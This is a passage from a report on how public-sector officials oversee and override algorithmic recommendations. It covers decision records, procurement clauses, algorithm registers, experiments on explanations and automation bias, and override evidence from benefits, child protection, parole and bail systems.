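| Corrected score | 0.38 without the address change | No, anyone can recalculate it |
| Decision | Override: the manager decides not to investigate, 12 June at 11:20 | Yes |
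| Reason | "The address change belongs to another person. Without it, the score is below the threshold." | Yes |
| Limits | This does not establish that the claim is correct, and new evidence could reopen it | Yes |
| Challenge | The claimant can dispute the data with the benefits office, and an auditor can reopen the decision | No, the council's rules show it |
| Repair | The manager reported the wrong match to the data team | No, the data team has the report |
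| Outcome | Payments continue. Add the result of the next routine review | Not known yet |

The council could recalculate both scores in six months, but that would not show what was on the manager's screen at 11:20 or what her reason was at the time.

Software can fill in most of the table. Its list of the pages the manager opened is particularly important. She couldn't have written that she hadn't read the employer's letter, because she didn't know it existed. The list shows that she didn't open it, which explains why her reason mentions only the address.

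The outcome stays open because nobody knows on 12 June whether the override was correct. If the next routine review finds that the claimant received too much, somebody can add that finding without changing the earlier entries.

### Getting the records from a supplier

A council that buys its model needs the supplier to provide much of the information for such a record. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that public bodies influence these systems mainly through procurement, so whatever the buyer doesn't specify is left to the supplier. They suggest turning general principles into requirements that the buyer can test. In their example, a case-handling system must let staff override every AI recommendation and must log both the recommendation and the final decision.

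This would not be enough to fill in the table. The council could add a clause such as:

> For every score, the supplier provides the inputs and their sources, the model version, the threshold and the explanation that staff saw. The council can export these records at any time during the contract and for a year after it ends. The supplier tells the council about model changes before they take effect. It keeps each old version working until the last appeal deadline for decisions that used it.

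Abbasi and colleagues also recommend that typical users try out realistic scenarios before the buyer accepts the system. The council could put a wrong address into a test claim and ask caseworkers to find it, override the flag and export the record. If they can't, the supplier would need to fix the system before the council accepts it. The proposal is conceptual, and Abbasi and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

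Cobbe and colleagues add that the buyer should be able to audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. They mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies, because the system belonged to another company and intellectual property rights protected it.

Even under a good contract, the supplier doesn't know which housing entry the caseworker opened, so the council's own software has to record that.

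### What public registers leave out

The public can't read decision records about other people, but many governments publish a register of their systems. UK departments publish entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government launched the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). The requirement does not cover local councils.

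*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that an entry in the UK register has two tiers: a general description for the public and a fuller account of how the system operates and what effects it has. Departments complete a standard template themselves. No regulator approves the entries, and departments face no penalties for failing to keep them up to date.

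It is hard to tell how many UK systems are missing from the UK register. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 133 entries in the register with 135 UK entries in a European list and could confirm only 6 matches. The two lists may use different names and definitions, so the other 129 entries in the European list are not necessarily missing from the UK register.

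Das and Guha looked for 23 kinds of information in registers and lists from around the world. They found a field for appeals only in the US inventory, and fields for risks only in the US and Dutch ones. However, Pi and colleagues report that UK entries include information on impact assessments and on measures to reduce risks. Das and Guha may have undercounted what the UK register contains, perhaps on appeals too. The US inventory had fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but agencies had completed only about 55% of those fields on average.

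*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, yet the entries rarely explain what training employees need to interpret the output or recognise errors. Many entries for systems that classify or summarise information don't mention any risk of error.

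One entry describes a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 collections of personal data. The entry doesn't make clear whether officers must act on a flag. The register also has no entry named Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, although Das and colleagues note that it could be listed under another name. They cite a study that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

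Das and colleagues studied the text of the register, so they can't tell how much training or guidance officials actually receive. But an outsider usually can't find out from the register how much say an official had in a decision.

### Privacy, time and writing for the record

The council's record contains sensitive information about the claimant. It also links to a stranger's address through the number of the housing entry, so only people with access to the housing register can see the address. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records can harm people if they leak, and can attract the interest of police or surveillance programmes. They recommend also recording who opens the records. The times in the council's record show how long staff spent on each claim, which the council could misuse to rank staff by speed.

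Deleting records early protects privacy but destroys evidence. As with its logs, the council could keep the full record until the deadlines for appeals and repayment demands have passed, then delete the names, reference numbers and free text but keep the factors, the score and the type of reason for any override. Three yes-or-no factors would be unlikely to identify anyone, but a rare combination of thirty might, so a council whose model uses that many would need to remove or group some.

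Records also take time to write. If the council flags 500 claims a month and caseworkers spend three minutes writing reasons for each decision, they spend 25 hours a month on reasons. Requiring reasons only for overrides would take 45 minutes a month if caseworkers overrode 15 flags. But agreeing would then always be quicker than overriding, which gives a tired caseworker a reason to agree. The council could instead ask for one sentence about what the caseworker checked, whatever the decision. At half a minute each, this would take about four hours a month.

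People may also write differently when they expect somebody to check the record. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

Standard phrases are harder to object to, but they can make a record useless. Brandes's format came with example records for five fields, and all five had the same text about how to challenge a decision. Software can search a month of overrides for repeated sentences, and a supervisor can then read those cases.

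How the council treats people whose records are honest also matters. If it disciplines the manager because the list of pages shows that she didn't open the employer's letter, the next manager may click through all 40 pages of a file without reading them, and the record will show every page as opened.

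## Do explanations help officials override the right cases?

The caseworker who caught the wrong address could see the three factors behind the score and open the source entry for each. That made one good override possible, but it doesn't show that explanations help in general. The same list could lead other caseworkers to accept flags they would otherwise have questioned, or to reject sound ones. Researchers have run experiments on this, but many of the experiments measure something slightly different.

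### What a good test measures

Some studies measure participants' self-reported trust in a system, but more trust is an improvement only when the advice is right. If a neat list of factors makes a caseworker trust the flag on the wrong address, it makes the decision worse.

Accuracy is a better measure, but it can fail to show what changed. Suppose the council takes 100 old flagged claims that investigators have fully checked, of which 70 were flagged correctly and 30 wrongly. Some caseworkers see only the score, and others also see the factors.

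| | Score only | Score and factors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides (of 30 wrong flags) | 18 | 12 |
| Mistaken overrides (of 70 right flags) | 12 | 6 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 76 | 76 |

Accuracy is the same in both columns. But when caseworkers see the factors, six more people face a needless investigation and investigators find six more incorrect claims. A council could reasonably prefer either result, but it can't choose between them unless the test counts both kinds of override.

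Knowing what people would have decided without the advice also helps separate the harm the advice does from mistakes they would have made anyway. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) counts a *negative consultation* when someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and a *positive consultation* when right advice corrects a wrong answer.

### Officials and advice they disagree with

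Automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines as such, would be the simplest reason for officials to miss a wrong flag. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it. Participants received a prediction that contradicted other evidence and came from either an algorithm or a human expert. There was no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the three samples, which were 605 citizens, another 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants.

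This result is limited because it compares the algorithm with a human expert. If participants followed wrong advice from both equally often, the experiment would show no automation bias, but a council would still have a problem with officials following wrong advice.

The experiment with 904 citizens also tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what one already believed. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In a benefits office, this could create unequal treatment even if the model made the same mistakes about every group. Suppose the system wrongly flags 30 claimants with foreign-sounding names and 30 with familiar ones. If caseworkers cancel 10 of the wrong flags in the first group and 20 in the second, 20 innocent people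 with foreign-sounding names face an investigation, compared with 10 with familiar names.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants and citizens differed in occupation as well as in when they took part, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered. Any such awareness could also fade, and officials may answer a survey more carefully than they work through a queue of claims.

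Unlike these three experiments, *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) varied whether the advice came with an explanation. In the study, 124 Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help fence off the area. For each crime they chose between two locations, with advice from a mock AI system that predicted the offenders' escape routes. The advice either fitted or contradicted the officers' professional intuition, and some of it came with a short, simple explanation of why the system recommended one location over the other.

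Selten and colleagues found across 294 responses that officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their intuition. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust, although a sample of this size could miss a small effect. The researchers conclude that even a well-explained recommendation doesn't overturn an officer's intuition.

What they call confirmation bias isn't always a mistake. An officer who knows the streets has good reason to doubt a system that sends him to a dead end. The experiment measured whether officers trusted and followed the advice, not whether their intuition was better than the system. If the same habit is common in benefits offices, caseworkers will seldom let a flag change their judgment, whether the judgment is sound or mistaken.

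### An experiment in which visible rules helped

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports the most encouraging result for explanations. Participants decided whether to grant asylum requests and residence permits in the Netherlands. In one condition, a system of coded rules suggested a decision, and participants could look at the rules and the input data. In another, a machine-learning system gave a suggestion and a level of certainty. Half of the suggestions in each condition were wrong.

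| Average number of right decisions out of 30 | No advice | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced participants | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Everyone | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Of the 30 suggestions, 15 were right, so participants who averaged 25.80 correct cases must have overridden at least 10.80 of the 15 wrong suggestions on average. For the machine-learning system, the minimum is 9.65. Janssen and colleagues don't report correct and mistaken overrides separately, so the true difference in correct overrides could be larger or smaller.

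It is also uncertain whether participants did better because they could check the advice. The rules on the screen may have reminded them how to apply the legislation they had received at the start, so they could have worked out the answer themselves and ignored the suggestion. The machine-learning results raise the same doubt. Participants who received advice that was right half the time, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, still did better than those without advice. The level of certainty may have helped them, or the suggestion may have made them look at the case again.

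Experience made more difference than the rules did. Experienced participants without any advice did better than inexperienced ones with visible rules. Janssen and colleagues emphasise the combination of understanding and experience, but they found no statistical interaction between the type of support and experience, so each seems to have helped separately.

Most participants were master's students on programmes oriented towards government work. Those described as "experienced" had applied for a Dutch permit themselves, so they knew the procedure as applicants rather than from deciding hundreds of applications. Janssen and colleagues also tested a few civil servants and saw no reason to think that their results differed, but there were too few to establish this statistically.

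Few participants caught all or nearly all of the mistakes, even when shown the rules. Janssen and colleagues therefore suggest involving more than one person in such decisions. Participants could not ask for more information, whereas a caseworker can phone the claimant.

### Explanations that increase agreement without improving decisions

A language model can turn a list of factors into a fluent paragraph, which may be easier to read but harder to question. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time on these tasks. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read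 a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. But participants followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase was weaker with mildly persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The result for neutral explanations is the most relevant to a benefits office, since an agency would probably choose that style.

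Marusich and colleagues found that much of the additional agreement was with wrong predictions, though they treat this analysis as exploratory because they hadn't planned it as a main test. In the council's table, too, the factors made caseworkers override less often without making them more accurate.

Matschak and colleagues studied how explanations can have opposing effects on people's use of AI advice. In their online experiment, 200 participants classified prices with an AI's help, and some saw which features had influenced its recommendation. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the result, both of which were associated with more negative consultations. The researchers found no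 comparable effects on positive consultations, so people didn't offset the harm by accepting more good corrections.

Whether explanations help or hurt overall therefore depends on which effect is stronger. The experiment didn't randomly assign how much people trusted the AI or held it responsible, so other differences between participants may explain part of these associations. Managers can still use the finding on responsibility by telling caseworkers plainly that they have to answer for the decision.

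The strongest evidence against written rationales comes from a field experiment in which they made evaluators more likely to follow an AI's recommendations without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 solutions submitted to a competition. Some worked without AI, some saw its recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and some also read its rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection.

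The 2025 abstract reports that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. A 2026 version, *Innovating with Generative AI*, reports that only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions compared with human judgment alone. In both versions, adding a rationale brought no benefit.

The 2026 version also concludes that narratives suppress correct overrides, which it calls *productive overrides*, "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification" (quoted in Wright 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Evaluators who read a rationale were particularly likely to accept mistaken rejections. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the experiment, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time with or without a rationale, and 54% of the time if they never saw its recommendations. If those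 figures are right, the rationale changed which recommendations evaluators agreed with more than how often they agreed.

"Mistaken" here means that the evaluators disagreed with a panel of experts. Nobody yet knows which ideas would have succeeded. Wright calls the evaluators experienced, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners among them. Rejecting an idea differs from investigating a claimant, but both can feel like the cautious choice. If a language model writes "Investigation recommended" and gives three good reasons, a hurried official can sign it without further work.

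### Warnings that the AI may be biased

An explanation can also describe the system's unfairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans without professional experience of parole decided whether to release candidates whose profiles the researchers had adapted from real criminal records. Each participant made decisions without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Average accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. When participants denied parole, they were right 63% of the time with the chart, 53% with the recommendation alone, and 45% without AI.

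Daish and colleagues report that the chart also made decisions fairer. For each participant, they measured the size of the accuracy gap between decisions about black and white candidates, and between decisions about men and women. The gaps shrank, but participants also made more decisions in the conditions with AI, which reduces the gap expected from chance. The last column shows the average gap chance would produce if every participant treated both groups identically and was right 60% of the time.

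| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | about 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | about 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | about 14 |

With eight decisions, a participant judges only four candidates from each racial group, so a single lucky guess changes accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. With 32 decisions, luck matters much less. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results. But the measured gaps are so close to what chance would produce that the study is weak evidence for an improvement in fairness.

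The researchers also generated the charts from random numbers rather than a real model, and made half the recommendations wrong, to keep control over the experiment. A participant who became suspicious because of a chart therefore could not have been right about the AI's bias.

In another experiment, described in McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Its explanations highlighted either words about the job, such as "research", or words that revealed gender, such as "she". Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when it highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate. A benefits office that shows caseworkers a nationality factor should expect a similar result. Caseworkers may be right to object to the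 factor, but that doesn't help them judge whether a particular claim is correct.

### Why the results differ

An explanation is most likely to help when it reveals an error that the official can recognise. The explanation "recent address change" helped the caseworker because she could open the entry and see a different date of birth. Janssen and colleagues deliberately included wrong input data and unsuitable rules, and participants who could see the data and rules had a chance to notice these faults. Marusich's participants had only a table of facts about a stranger and nothing to check it against, so they could judge only whether the explanation sounded plausible.

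This also limits how much a faithful list of factors can help. If past investigators' habits inflated the weight for late income reports, the list will look sensible in every case, and caseworkers can't find the error by reading claims one at a time.

Expertise helps people recognise errors, but it also gives them firmer opinions. The students who had been through the Dutch permit system made better decisions than the others, while the police officers mostly followed advice that confirmed what they thought. A caseworker with twenty years' experience may spot an odd address immediately but dismiss a correct warning about a claimant who reminds her of an honest one.

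The time it takes to check a flag could explain why some explanations work better than others. Suppose one flag in 20 contains a data error and a caseworker needs 10 minutes to check each file. She then spends 200 minutes for each error she finds. If the explanation links every factor to its source entry and cuts each check to two minutes, she spends 40. A paragraph of fluent reasons doesn't shorten the check, and after reading it she may think she doesn't need to check.

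Better models make this problem harder. If only one flag in 200 contains an error, even the two-minute check takes 400 minutes per error found. A caseworker who has checked 150 flags without finding an error can easily justify skipping the next one. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it.

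Participants in online experiments also face different incentives from officials. Marusich and colleagues paid people $5 for about 20 minutes and told them after every choice whether it was right. Officials seldom get such quick feedback, and overriding the advice can take effort, as it does for the Swedish caseworkers who have to argue for an override.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If explanations make people stop checking, an agency could ask for their judgment before showing them the recommendation. Psychologists call this kind of design *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think when they otherwise might not. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. The designs slightly reduced over-reliance, particularly on wrong recommendations, but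 didn't significantly improve overall performance. Participants also liked them least, which is another reason not to judge a design by satisfaction.

A small reduction in over-reliance could still matter to a council that cares more about sparing innocent claimants than about overall accuracy. But people who commit to an answer may stick to it despite good advice, as the police officers seemed to do with their intuitions. A test would therefore need to count mistaken overrides as well as over-reliance.

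The council's system sends caseworkers only flagged claims, so they know the advice before they open the file. To get an independent judgment, the council would have to mix in some unflagged claims and hide which ones were flagged. This would take more time, but it would let caseworkers catch incorrect claims with low scores.

In *ensembling*, the official and the AI judge the same case separately, and the agency combines their answers. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* compared public managers' assessments of 695 real job candidates' profiles with an AI's, and found signs that combining them could reduce ethnic bias. The analysis was exploratory and covered only hiring.

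Combining judgments works best when the official and the AI make different mistakes and neither is clearly better. Averaging would be a poor way to handle the flagged claim. If the manager's own estimate was 0.20, averaging it with the model's 0.67 would give about 0.44, which happens to be below the threshold. But once she knows that the address belongs to somebody else, she should correct the model's score instead of averaging it with hers.

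### Evidence for and against several possibilities

Miller proposes that decision-support tools stop recommending answers in many cases. He describes two imaginary friends with good judgment, Bluster, who always says what to do and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

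Miller calls the Prudence approach *evaluative AI*, or hypothesis-driven decision support. The official names the possibilities she wants to consider, or the tool helps her narrow them down. The tool then shows the evidence for and against each one and the trade-offs between them. Miller bases this on research finding that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely explanations, then look for facts that support or undermine each one. A recommendation can fix their attention on a single answer before they have done this.

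For the flagged claim, a caseworker might consider three possibilities: the claimant hid income, the employer caused the delay in reporting it, or the council mixed up its records. The late income report fits the first two, so it does little to tell them apart. The employer's letter supports the second, and the different date of birth on the housing entry supports the third. Comparing the possibilities this way gives the caseworker a reason to look for the letter, which she would not get from "0.67, investigate" alone.

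The council's model could supply very little of this evidence, because all three of its factors raise the score. A person, or perhaps a language model, would have to search the file for evidence on each possibility, and could miss the letter, which the summary also left out.

Miller argues for the design but doesn't test whether it improves decisions. The vote for Prudence shows what people think they would like, and Miller describes research in which many people barely engage with explanations. They might skim two columns of evidence as quickly as one. He recommends the approach only for less frequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the official has time to explore. The council couldn't use it for all 500 flags a month, but it could use it before stopping somebody's payments.

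*Innovating with Generative AI* similarly suggests having an AI make the strongest possible case for a new idea before evaluators score it. It also suggests withholding rationales altogether during screening. A public body can't discard the reasons, because claimants and courts may ask for them. It could still show a caseworker the facts and their sources first, ask for a provisional judgment, and then reveal the score and the factors. All of this would remain in the decision record.

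### How far the results apply to managers

Only the ensembling study took its sample from public managers. In a survey experiment, 538 of them gave AI advice and human advice equal weight, and they may have given the AI more when the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring is unlawful. The experiment didn't test whether either adviser deserved the weight it got. Equal weight is sensible if the AI and the colleague are about equally reliable and have looked at different evidence. Equal weight would be a mistake for the flagged claim, because the caseworker had opened the housing entry, which the model couldn't do.

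No experiment described here tests whether explanations help public managers make more correct overrides and fewer mistaken ones. The evidence on managers doesn't involve explanations, the police study involves them but measures trust, and the studies that measure accuracy mostly use students or people recruited online.

The results from online workers probably apply best to a manager who signs decisions without opening the files. Much like Marusich's participants, she has a short text about a stranger, little time and no easy way to check it. I expect a fluent rationale to make her agree more often without making her more accurate. A caseworker who can open the records and phone the claimant is more like the participants who could inspect the rules and data, so she is more likely to benefit from a list of factors.

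A manager also reviews caseworkers' overrides, which means weighing a person's reasons against a score, and chooses what appears on caseworkers' screens. None of these experiments covers either task. She would learn more about what to put on the screens from a test in her own office than from another study of students.

The council could give caseworkers old claims whose outcome it already knows, and randomly show the factors on some and only the score on others. If the factors raise the share of wrong flags that caseworkers catch from 40% to 60%, the council needs about 95 wrong flags in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If 30 in every 100 old claims are wrongly flagged, that means roughly 630 claims, and more if a few caseworkers judge most of them. A small council may need to run the test jointly with neighbouring councils.

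## What do override records from public agencies show?

An agency's software can record how often officials override its recommendations, so the agency can find the override rate without running an experiment. Managers are therefore more likely to see this rate than any other measure of oversight, but it doesn't show whether the overrides were right. If officials override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, the rate is 10% whether all of those overrides were right or none were.

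| | Officials accept | Officials override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Advice is wrong | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The system alone is right in 870 cases, or 87.0%. Overrides lower this to 850, or 85.0%, because officials replace right advice 60 times and correct only 40 of the system's 130 errors, about 31%. If all 100 overrides had corrected errors, the override rate would still be 10%, but 97% of the decisions would be right.

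When there are only two options, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

A very low override rate means that officials corrected errors in very few cases, because each correction requires an override. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that staff changed the system's choice in 0.58% of cases. If the system was wrong about 5% of people, staff corrected at most 12% of its errors, even if every change was right. If it was wrong about only 0.5%, they could have corrected every error.

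### Outcomes that nobody observes

Few agencies can fill in the whole table, because investigators examine a claim when a caseworker accepts the flag, but usually nobody examines it when the caseworker overrides the flag. The council would then know that 810 of the 900 accepted flags were right, but not how many of the 100 overrides were correct. The caseworkers could have raised accuracy from 81% to 91% if every override was correct, or lowered it from 91% to 81% if none were.

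The manager's override has the same gap, because the claimant may still have been overpaid for a reason unrelated to the address.

Judges and child protection workers face this problem too. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come to court. Similarly, a child protection agency learns much less about a family it never visits.

Even an observed outcome can mislead if the decision changed it. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines parole in the US state of Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 determines which of three levels of supervision is recommended. In 8,352 cases near the boundaries between levels, officers chose stricter supervision than recommended 1,254 times and more lenient supervision 941 times. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the parolees supervised more strictly than recommended, 63% of those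 supervised more leniently, and 62% of those whose officers followed the recommendation.

To separate the effect of the overrides from differences between parolees, Assamidanov and Powell relied on what they describe as random assignment of parole officers. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and lenient ones had no significant effect. This doesn't show that the officers assessed risk more accurately than the scores, because closer supervision might reduce reoffending even among people whose scores were right.

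### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The fault in Allegheny County's screening tool gave researchers an unusual way to study overrides, because they could compare the score displayed for each report of maltreatment with the score it should have received. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova looked at reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Call workers sent almost 60% of the reports whose displayed score was too low to investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they investigated whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated.

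Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, but only 57% of those it marked this way by mistake.

The researchers' 2022 follow-up to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests some automation bias, although it includes too few mistaken marks to establish this. Of the 10,946 reports it covers from after the tool's introduction, only 41 had a mistaken mark. Workers seemed to investigate these more often than similar reports without a mark, and the investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. This is compatible with the earlier finding that workers resisted mistaken marks more than justified ones, since the mistaken marks may still have caused some needless investigations.

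The fault was also not random, and families whose scores were too low may have been in visibly worse situations, which workers could have recognised from the phone call regardless of the score. The study also had investigators' findings only for families that workers chose to investigate. It is good evidence that workers didn't follow the score blindly, but it can't show what share of their overrides were correct.

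The follow-up also compared investigation rates by race. Workers using the tool investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring reports, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. Before the tool, the rates were 68% and 59%. The workers therefore kept the existing gap of nine percentage points instead of adopting the tool's gap of 15.

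Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistakes. The 2022 follow-up found no sign that workers reacted to the score differently depending on a child's race. The racial gap was smaller because workers considered other information as well as the score. A smaller gap is a good sign, but it doesn't show which individual overrides were right.

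### A trial that used hospital records

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) handled unobserved outcomes better by measuring harm to children with hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family.

One trial covered 4,681 cases in a US county where teams of about five child protection workers meet to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They didn't have to use the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

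Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so the reduction didn't come from following the score. Their discussion notes suggest that the score helped them focus on information it didn't contain, such as a recent change in the family. Perhaps they spent less effort searching the family's history because the score already summarised it.

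The trial measures the effect of giving teams a score, not the quality of each override. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a third group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills used the data to estimate how such a group would have done, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate depends on more assumptions than the 21% figure does. Hospital records also miss harm that never leads to an admission.

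The setting favoured good overrides. The workers understood what data the score used, had information the score lacked, and discussed each family with colleagues. A manager who signs decisions alone may have none of these advantages.

### Bail judges and the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large US city where an algorithm recommends whether to release defendants before trial. Bail judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

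A strict judge releases fewer people who go on to miss court or get arrested, but that doesn't mean she is better at predicting who will. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison assumes that the algorithm also releases 80, those with the lowest risk scores. The judge may have kept some of these people in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have missed court or been arrested if released.

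The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so all judges see similar defendants. More lenient judges release a larger share of defendants with low scores. By extending this trend to the point where a judge would release all of them, the researchers estimated how many would miss court or get arrested.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Without the random assignment, it would have been possible to conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse.

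The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups of judges apart. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

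The results for bail judges and child protection teams may differ partly because the two groups make different kinds of decisions. The judges are allowed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, which is what their algorithm predicts. Child protection teams must decide whether an investigation would help a child, but their score predicts only whether the child will enter foster care, so they have more to add. A benefits caseworker who can check the source entries also has something to add, but one who relies on how nervous a claimant sounds is more like the worse judges.

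### Time, blame and forms

Officials may follow advice because it protects them from blame. In a natural experiment with bail judges, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a bad outcome when they followed a recommendation.

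Public pressure can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The number of defendants who missed court or reoffended hardly changed, so the additional detentions seem to have achieved little.

Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for officials to routinely accept AI advice. In Spatola's research, people who received direct answers relied on them more over time and then missed even obvious errors. But when Snow interviewed frontline officials for *From satisficing to artificing*, most said they combined the tools with their own judgment, some ignored them, and few simply deferred.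 These are self-reports, and people may not notice how much a tool affects them.

A form can also make it easier to agree than to disagree. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. According to Computer Weekly, the group's 2025 complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, describes "design nudges" towards acceptance.

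In a statement quoted in a decision notice by the regulator, the ICO, the Home Office says that staff consider every recommendation and may accept or reject it, with no targets for either. It also says that IPIC makes no automated decisions and does no profiling. According to the Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), managers filter the recommendations and allocate them to work groups, so they also influence which cases staff see.

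These accounts are compatible, because an official can be free to reject any recommendation and still have to write more when she rejects one than when she accepts it. However, the claim about explanations depends on how Privacy International, a party to the dispute, reads the documents.

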